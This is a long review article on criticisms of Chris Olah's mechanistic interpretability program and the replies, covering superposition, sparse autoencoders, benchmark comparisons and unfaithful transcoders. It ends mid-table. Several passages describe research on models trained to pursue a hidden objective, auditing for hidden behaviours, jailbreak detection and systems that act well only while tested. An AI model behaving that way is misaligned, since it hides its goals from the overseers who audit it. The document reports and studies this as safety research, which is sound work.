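# Criticisms of Chris Olah's mechanistic interpretability program and the replies

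## What Olah set out to do and why he thinks it could make AI safer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total. Training sets the weights automatically, so no engineer writes the procedure by which the finished network recognises a dog or completes a sentence. In a February 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah compared a trained network to a compiled program that never had source code. He aims to produce something like the missing source code.

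Olah worked at Google Brain, then led the interpretability team at OpenAI, and later co-founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Much of the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability comes from papers he wrote or co-wrote.

### Features and circuits

The program's founding statement is an essay of March 2020. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, all of which they labelled speculative:

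- Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for a given input). Sometimes that direction is a single neuron, sometimes a fixed mixture of several.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves.
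- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They called this universality.

Their main example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In one early layer, certain neurons fire at curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a particular orientation, and together they cover the full circle. The images the team generated to excite one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When the team rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family began to fire.

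The team then looked at the weights. Each curve detector takes its input mainly from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so at each point short pieces of curve running in the right direction excite the neuron, and pieces running the opposite way inhibit it. Finally, the team set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, using only their understanding of it, and the result behaved much like the original. They conceded that they could not explain many of the smaller weights and that the neurons might, in rare cases, also respond to something other than curves.

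The follow-up article *Curve Detectors* explains why the researchers put so much work into one kind of neuron. If every neuron were meaningful, and the connections formed meaningful circuits, there would be a path to reverse-engineering whole networks. The evidence for universality was much weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, and called this evidence anecdotal. They did not think the program would collapse without universality, but researchers might then have to study only a few important models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

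### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires at cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make the weights very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues found a clue to why these neurons exist in a circuit where a neuron that detected only cars fed a group of neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They suggested that the network was saving neurons by storing the car feature across neurons that also detected other things, and named this superposition.

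Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper with Olah as its last author, made the idea precise. Take three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, and only two neurons. The network could give two of the features a neuron each and drop the third. Or it could give all three a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

*a* = (1, 0), *b* = (−0.5, 0.87), *c* = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores features by adding up the directions of the ones present. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair of numbers by that feature's pair, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the products. A standard operation called a ReLU then replaces negative results with zero.

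| Features present | What the two neurons hold | Readings for *a*, *b*, *c* | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| *a* and *b* | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s in the first row are interference. The directions overlap, so the presence of *a* changes the readings for *b* and *c*. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes this interference completely. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are present, none is recovered. The arrangement therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, about one in a hundred of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, the share is four in seven.

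Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to do this kind of packing and found the same trade-off. A network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when all five were common. When the features were rare, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The team also trained networks to compute absolute values on features in superposition, so superposition allows computation as well as storage. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. But the results fitted the observation that clean neurons are scarcer in language models than in vision models, since most of what a language model has to represent is rare. In his talk, Olah guessed that his own name might come up once in a hundred million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word).

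Cammarata, one of the people who first proposed superposition, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he writes that he and Olah misread the car circuit. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he now finds that no later neuron recovers the supposedly hidden car feature. He attributes the muddle in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in its architecture, and reports that when he retrained the network with ordinary improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives superposition as the standard account, and everything Olah's team built between 2022 and 2025 assumes it.

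### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that no single neuron marks, researchers have to search for them. The cleanest solution would have been to train networks without superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity* but abandoned it. Even when they forced a network to activate only one neuron at a time, neurons still took on several meanings. They showed why with an example of a single neuron and four equally likely cases. If the neuron separates one case from the other three, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it splits the cases into two pairs, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours a neuron with more than one meaning.

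They turned instead to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder takes the activation vector *x*, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a ReLU. This yields a long list of numbers *fᵢ*, one for each feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each *fᵢ* by that feature's learned direction *dᵢ* and adds everything up, along with a constant, to give a reconstruction *x̂*. Training minimises the average of

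‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *fᵢ* ‖*dᵢ*‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the active features, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE will give up for a shorter description. (The length ‖*dᵢ*‖ is there so that the SAE cannot dodge the penalty by shrinking the *fᵢ* and stretching the directions.)

The triangle shows why the penalty matters. The activation (1, 0) equals both 1·*a* and 2·*a* + 1·*b* + 1·*c*, because the three directions sum to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes toward the first, which uses only one feature. The formula doesn't refer to human concepts, so researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, by looking at which inputs activate it and what happens when they change its value.

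Bricken and colleagues started with a small language model that had one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the model's activations, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features closely. Some of its features responded to a single kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

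Seven months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported results from SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some researchers call the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct "dark matter". About 65% of the features in the largest SAE never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

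The features were strikingly abstract. One fired at both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text. Many responded to the same concept in different languages. The team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations for each of four hand-picked features. Strong activations matched the proposed meaning, while weak ones matched it less well. The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires every time its concept appears. They also found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security holes in code, but cautioned readers not to make too much of these, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

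A list of features does not describe how they interact. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah returned to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, and redescribed them as operations on features. For instance, a head that copies turns the feature "X is present" into the feature "say X". The larger effort of 2025 was the attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. The program was now trying to explain large models one response at a time, and the reliability of these graphs was disputed.

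Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused mainly on a full account of the mechanisms, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned reasoning that they do not put into words.

### From understanding to safety

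Olah gave an early version of his safety argument in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, and a more ambitious one two years later in Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Tests of behaviour cover only the situations that somebody thought to test. A system can also do the right thing for the wrong reasons, for example because it is after a reward and has no interest in helping, and then behave differently when circumstances change.
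2. Safety calls for a stronger kind of statement: in no situation will the model deliberately do X, where X might be lying to people or manipulating them.
3. Nobody can try every situation. But the model's behaviour comes from its features and the circuits that join them, and a complete set of features is something researchers could go through one by one.
4. So if they had that complete set, and knew how the features interact, they could check whether any of them takes part in deliberately doing X.

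The fourth step requires more than a search for bad features because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, any model that represents the world will represent deception. The useful finding would be that the model's deception features play no part in certain circuits. Olah admits that he does not know how to define "deliberately". He calls the whole idea vague and highly speculative, and describes it as a "north star" with a significant chance of not working.

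He sees two obstacles, superposition and scale. Superposition worries him more, because a feature that nobody has found might be the one that matters. As for scale, he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood by 2021 had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He was still fairly hopeful. Features often come in families, like the curve detectors, and a researcher who understands the family does not need to study each member separately. AI systems might also do much of the work, though he was uneasy about relying on one AI to assess another. He did not say how quickly all this could happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later gave a timetable.

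In the interview, Olah described several fallbacks in case the program did not fully succeed. Researchers might understand only part of a model, such as its social reasoning, but well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative right now. If even that proved too hard, they might catch some problems some of the time, which would give developers a chance to start again, or at least give society an idea of how common such problems are.

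### An early natural science

The same outlook shapes Olah's view of how the field should work. In 2020 he and his colleagues argued that interpretability did not yet have what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, because researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use, or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks to score each method, which Stephen Casper and other critics later demanded of Olah's program, and others wanted to study whether explanations help users. Olah and his colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies an organism, and making claims about it that could be proven false. For example, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. Such claims cover only small parts of a network, but they hoped that, with enough effort, claims about a whole model could be broken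 down into claims about circuits.

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah explained why he would not start with the questions people care about. Suppose a researcher expects an image network to contain a dog-head detector and looks for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to detect one chosen concept. The probe may well succeed at a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together they predict a dog's head accurately. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector. Olah thinks networks are full of such traps, and that a field at this stage learns more when researchers follow their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than when they reason backwards from safety goals.

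## Selected examples and the demand for tools that beat simpler ones

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made a detailed case against this way of working in a series of posts in 2023. He looks at interpretability as an engineer. To him, a tool for looking inside a network is a means of finding and fixing faults, and it has to compete with every other means of doing so. He had no quarrel with exploratory research as such, and he thanked Olah for discussing the argument with him. But exploration took up most of the field's effort, and researchers were presenting it as work for the safety of real people. He had four objections:

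- The results are cherry-picked. The cover of Olah's 2017 article on feature visualization (generating images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible) shows pictures that are easy to describe, while typical ones from a deep layer are much murkier. In *Zoom In*, Olah and his colleagues chose a few circuits out of a vast number and did not correct for all the other stories they could have tried.
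- The tasks are toys. A person can guess how a network might detect a curve. Engineers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program, and Casper doubts that dangerous failures will come from mechanisms that simple.
- The work depends on expert labour. Somebody has to think of the right hypothesis for each mechanism. Casper thought that automating this step was the only mechanistic work safety researchers should prioritise.
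- It has produced no competitive tools. Casper wanted researchers to predict how a model handles new inputs, control it through edits, or replace it with a simpler program, and to do so better than people who use other methods.

He made a partial exception for the work on curve detectors, which he thought was so thorough that it left little room for doubt, but which explained something very simple. He also doubted Olah's hope of showing that a model will never deliberately do X, since tiny changes to an input, often invisible to people, regularly make networks behave unexpectedly.

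### Two experiments on looking at examples

Casper's evidence included *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), which studied InceptionV1, the network in which Olah's team had found curve detectors. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly excited one feature map (a set of neurons that respond to the same thing in different parts of the picture), then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 82% of the time with Olah's generated images as references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs.

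So the generated images were informative, but less so than the simpler method. A reader of Casper's post objected that the two methods serve different purposes. The photographs that excite a neuron may have several things in common, and a generated image can show which of them matters. Casper accepted that, but still wanted to see the benefit in a test.

The experiment supports the charge of cherry-picking less than Casper's use of it suggests. Participants did only slightly better on feature maps that Olah's team had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the charge, because the main experiment had only ten participants (a second, with 23, replicated the main findings) and the test photographs were all extreme cases.

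The other experiment is more damaging. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried to interpret neurons in the language model BERT by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with the dates of events, and those from novels described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have reached a neat but wrong interpretation.

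Two annotators then judged sets of ten sentences. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and for only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences, but they also found one for 27 of 33 random directions in the space of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the top ten in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. They add that each collection of texts fills a different region.

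A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the concept a researcher sees in them. For the curve detectors, the team also read the weights and built a working replacement by hand. The labels on SAE features depend much more on top examples.

### Ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, sixteen days before Templeton and colleagues published their results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper predicted what Anthropic's next SAE paper would contain. The list survives in a question on a prediction-market site, Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. In plainer words:

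| Prediction | Probability | Casper's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates features and judge whether it is coherent | 99% | met |
| Researchers turn hand-picked features up or down to test what they do | 95% | met |
| A hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | met |
| Fine-tuning through the SAE beats standard methods | 20% | not met |
| A model running through its SAE loses abilities outside the SAE's training data | 20% | not met |
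| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data contained | 25% | not met |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that the data did not contain | 5% | not met |
| Using the SAE to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | not met |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | not met |
| Making arbitrary edits, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | not met |

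Casper scored the paper at −0.74 and said it had fallen short of his expectations. Under his rule, a prediction with probability *p* adds 1 − *p* if it comes true and subtracts *p* if it does not. The total is therefore the number of successes minus the sum of the probabilities, or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

That is a shortfall of less than one accomplishment. If the ten events were independent (they surely weren't), Casper's own numbers gave about a one-in-three chance that all of the last seven would fail. Everything he had put above 50% happened and nothing he had put below 50% did, which makes this the single most likely result. The verdicts in the table are stronger evidence than the score, because the seven failures include all the tasks on which Anthropic might have shown that SAEs beat other methods. Manifold users later bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten within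 a year on a model of similar quality, and the question resolved to "no".

Casper went further and wrote that he was beginning to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach better than practical safety work did. He criticized the lack of peer review and the paper's failure to discuss the BERT illusion. He also objected to promotional posts and sweeping claims, such as the claim that SAEs produce interpretable features for large models. He linked this publicity to a policy memo in which the investment firm a16z told lawmakers that recent advances had solved the black-box problem.

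Commenters replied that Anthropic had never called the problem solved. Olah had just told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, though he added that the scariest one no longer looked like a roadblock. One commenter blamed a16z, not Anthropic, for the false claim. Casper thought these points were basically fair but still held that broad claims encourage such misunderstandings. The exchange doesn't establish anyone's motives. The lack of comparisons with other methods is easier to check, and the commenters had a weaker reply to that criticism. One pointed to the paper's demonstrations of steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by changing the value of a feature. Casper replied that Anthropic had chosen the edits to suit the tool and hadn't compared them with anything else.

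Later in 2024, forecasters gave sparse autoencoders a 63% chance of beating baselines on some practical task within a year, and Casper called that surprisingly low.

### The signal of structure

Olah has not answered Casper by name, but in 2024 he and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay on why striking examples can count as good evidence. They start from the idea that interpretability is a young science. In a mature science, researchers have a few well-understood hypotheses and can choose a metric to distinguish between them. A nineteenth-century physicist who wanted to explain the Sun's energy could not have done this, because nuclear fusion was not yet a known hypothesis. Researchers in that position first have to find out which hypotheses to consider, and a single number gives them too little information to do that.

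To judge whether what they see is real, researchers look for what Olah and Jermyn call the signal of structure, which is a pattern too complex to be noise, an artefact of the instrument, or something from another source. Olah and Jermyn's main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. In their view, nobody needed error bars to believe the drawing, and it would have been just as convincing if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out. They think the same of the weights between curve detectors.

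This is a good reply to one version of the cherry-picking charge, because one striking case is enough to show that networks contain some intelligible structure. The essay says of the curve weights, "We could argue over interpretation, but there's clearly something there!" That doesn't help much with Casper's other worries, including what an engineer could do with the structure. Real structure can also be hard to interpret. Hooke saw the walls of dead cork cells, and biologists took more than 150 years to establish that cells are the units of living things. The patterns in BERT were also real, and far from random, but they came from the way sentences cluster. The essay warns that some methods for highlighting the important parts of a picture produce impressive images that mostly reflect the picture itself, and it admits that qualitative researchers fool themselves very easily.

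They also argue against the kind of benchmark he wanted. They say researchers often define a metric, claim that it tracks something important, and then measure it carefully, even though the claim is the weak point. This had happened at Anthropic, where a change to SAE training looked promising in the summary numbers until the team inspected the features. The warning is fair for "interpretability" scores, but it has less force for tasks people already care about, such as catching dangerous requests.

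### Detecting dangerous requests

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic tried that task in 2024 in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained simple classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons, using SAE features as input and comparing them with a baseline that used raw activations. Features did about as well or slightly better on most of the synthetic prompts, provided the classifier took each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people.

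Features had a clearer lead over raw activations on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded. They scored 0.96 and the raw activations 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking. The team had trained the SAE in that test on a lot of extra biology text, which helped it. They called the raw activations a strong baseline and said they might be the better choice when performance matters most.

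Google DeepMind's interpretability team expected a similar advantage on unfamiliar inputs but did not find it. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test with Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training). They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with unseen jailbreaks. The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations.

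The probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team had predicted the reverse. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and these did worse too, so the SAE had probably lost information that mattered for the task.

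Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because nothing guarantees that a rule using a few human concepts will beat one using all the available information. Another reader added that a model's notion of harmful intent may differ slightly from the dataset's. A probe trained on the dataset's labels would then do better even if the SAE had found the model's notion. A member of the DeepMind team answered that people care about harmful intent, and that a tool that cannot find it has a problem, whatever the reason.

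Marks has a point about what the experiment can show about SAEs in general, but other comparisons had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but that simple baselines achieved similar results. They reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE classifiers did not consistently beat baselines under difficult conditions either. They also suspected that an SAE's reconstruction error, the usual measure of its quality, is a poor guide to its usefulness, which lends some support to Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics.

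How well SAEs compare with simpler tools depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Some favourable results came from comparing SAE classifiers with classifiers that used only the activations at the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues used a baseline that combined information from the whole text. The survey does not attribute every disagreement between studies to the choice of baseline.

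### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, which should have favored the SAEs. The methods were tested on detecting a concept in a text and on steering the model to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. For steering, a language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall.

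| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
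| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and SAEs also did worse than the simple difference of averages on both tasks. But much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection came from bad feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the score for counting words, but steering did not improve.

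Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that better labels can improve steering too. They matched SAE features to the tags that Stack Exchange users put on their posts, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and used those to steer the larger Gemma model. On several forums, the scores came close to LoRA's score in AxBench but remained below prompting's.

The comparison was not quite equal, however, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier paper and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts may have been easier, since prompting also did better on them. They also found cases where the grading model gave no credit to an answer that plainly contained the concept. They themselves describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

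SAEs do outperform raw activations on some tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), they were better at matching formal mathematics in the language Lean with its counterparts in three other formal languages, by margins of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30. On ordinary program code, the differences were small and did not consistently favor either method, and comparing the text directly worked better in all seven programming languages.

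### Finding what nobody has labelled

Training a linear probe requires labelled examples of what it should detect. Olah worries about problems that nobody has thought of, and an SAE might have an advantage in finding those because it learns its features without labels. Marks sees most of the value of SAEs in a slightly different case, where people know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but cannot collect data that isolates it.

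Marks and his colleagues had demonstrated this in 2024. Their classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They corrected it by finding and removing the SAE features related to gender, without using any examples that separated gender from profession. Casper, who had expected to find holes in the paper, thought it was pretty great, though the task was still a toy one. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks conceded that the task had been easier than he thought, but maintained that harder cases would need something like his method. Another researcher doubted that such cases would come up often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

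Anthropic's auditing experiment of March 2025 came closer to the situation Olah has in mind. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, none of which knew the objective, to investigate the model. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, with SAEs among their tools, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and failed, but it also lacked the training data, so its failure does not show that the SAEs made the difference. Marks, who worked on the experiment, later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that people can learn more from training data without interpretability than he had realised.

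A larger comparison, *AuditBench*, followed in February 2026. AI agents used different sets of tools to try to uncover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour in 56 models. The agents did best overall with tools that only question the model from outside, as long as researchers had built a procedure around them. Tools that look inside the model helped on some targets. The raw output of the SAE tool was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers had to add several stages of filtering. They caution that the ranking may not hold for problems that arise on their own in future models, because they trained each behaviour into its model deliberately and narrowly.

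## What sparse autoencoders miss and distort

An SAE can help an auditor only if its dictionary contains the features that matter. In July 2024, two months after Anthropic published its SAE results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Olah wrote in Anthropic's research updates that the dictionary seemed to contain only a small fraction of the model's features.

### Features too rare to find

By Olah's count, the SAE had found 13 million features, some of which represented neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred shops, streets and parks, which suggested that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE found, and probably more.

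He gave no total. Multiplying the whole dictionary's 13 million features by his factor of 100 gives 1.3 billion, but this is only an illustration, because the ratio for San Francisco may not hold for chemistry or French grammar. The argument also assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each coffee shop it can recall, when it might instead combine existing features, such as those for the street and the type of business.

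Rare features are hard to learn for two reasons. First, the training data contains few examples of them. If a feature appears once in 100 million tokens, as Olah once guessed of his own name, the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used for training would contain it about 80 times. Second, the dictionary has limited room. A feature that is a hundred times rarer than another, but equally strong when it appears, reduces the average reconstruction error by a hundredth as much, so training fills the dictionary with common features first. Templeton and colleagues found that how often a city, animal or chemical element occurred in the data predicted whether an SAE had a feature for it.

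Olah called the features that sparse autoencoders miss "dark matter." He compared the autoencoder to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars, and thought that features below some level of rarity might be effectively impossible to find without a far more efficient method. He added that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. That is true for predicting ordinary text, but his safety argument depends on checking a complete set of features, and those involved in deception could be rare because a model might have very few occasions to deceive anyone.

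Even the features the SAE did find matched their labels imperfectly. In the same updates, three of Olah's colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 short passages for the concepts behind the four hand-picked features in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features did not fit their concepts perfectly, and the team found some evidence that a broad topic was split among several features. An auditor therefore can't conclude that the model isn't representing deception just because one "deception" feature is inactive.

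### The part that SAEs fail to reconstruct

Other researchers use "dark matter" to mean an SAE's whole reconstruction error. Rare features that the SAE misses contribute to this error, but may not account for all of it.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model has to continue its computation from an SAE's imperfect reconstruction at a single layer, its predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed, but warned that the conversion into computing power is difficult, and he still expected SAEs to be useful.

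Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find out what the error consists of. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation. They fitted it on 150,000 of the activations and tested it on the rest. If the error were random noise, the formula would fail. In fact it predicted about half of the error vector, and a similar formula predicted over 90% of the variation in the error's size. (The results differed a lot between SAEs, from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for the size.)

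The predictable half shrank with larger SAE dictionaries, as one would expect if larger SAEs were picking up features that smaller ones had missed. The unpredictable half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was the same, but it fell a little in some other layers.

So a larger SAE may find the coffee shops and still leave a remainder that no increase in size removes. Engels and colleagues tested whether this remainder consisted of undiscovered features by training new SAEs on the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part did only slightly worse, leaving 59% of the variance unexplained against 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The remainder also hurt the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it isn't harmless noise. A more powerful encoder cut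 the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

### Features of the network or of the text

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found what looked like brain activity tracking the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that SAEs and other interpretability methods are open to similar errors.

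Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, yet an automatic scoring procedure rated their features about as interpretable as those of trained models. The features that sparse autoencoders find in a trained model may therefore reflect the text researchers feed in rather than anything the model learned.

Anthropic had run a version of this test in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The team could make little sense of others, which fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of LaTeX or code. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

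Features for single tokens probably explain much of the 2025 result as well. "Fires on this word" is an easy description to write and verify, so it gets a high automatic score. The experiment is a good reason to distrust such scores, but it is much weaker evidence about the most abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because a random network would be very unlikely to respond in the same way to the name of a bridge and a photograph of it.

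In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The features could still all be real, because if a model has over a billion features and an SAE has room for a small fraction of them, two SAEs might learn different ones. Olah's safety argument depends on having a list of the features the model truly uses, but Paulo and Belrose took the more cautious view that an SAE should not be treated as such a list, only as a useful way of dividing up the activations.

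### The right output by the wrong mechanism

An SAE describes what the activations contain. Anthropic and others moved to transcoders to find out how a layer turns one set of features into the next. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to imitate the layer's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admitted that he had underappreciated how radical this change was. Different algorithms can produce the same output, so a transcoder might match a layer's results with a mechanism that the layer does not use. He thought this problem was central to whether the program could achieve its hope of "explanations we can really deeply trust".

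His example is a small network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this with two neurons per number:

*yᵢ* = ReLU(*xᵢ*) + ReLU(−*xᵢ*)

One neuron handles positive inputs and the other negative ones. A transcoder trained on random inputs found this mechanism easily. Olah then set about 5% of the training inputs to the same vector, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

To handle *p* by the real mechanism, a transcoder needs three active features. It can also use a single feature that recognises *p* as a whole and outputs *p*, and the penalty on active features favours this. The transcoder duly learned such a feature:

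*p* · ReLU(λ *p*·*x* − *b*)

The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stayed off when *p* appeared. The original network does not treat *p* specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not.

With the illustrative values λ = 1 and *b* = 2, the difference looks like this for the first three numbers:

| Input | Original network | Memorised feature alone |
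|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
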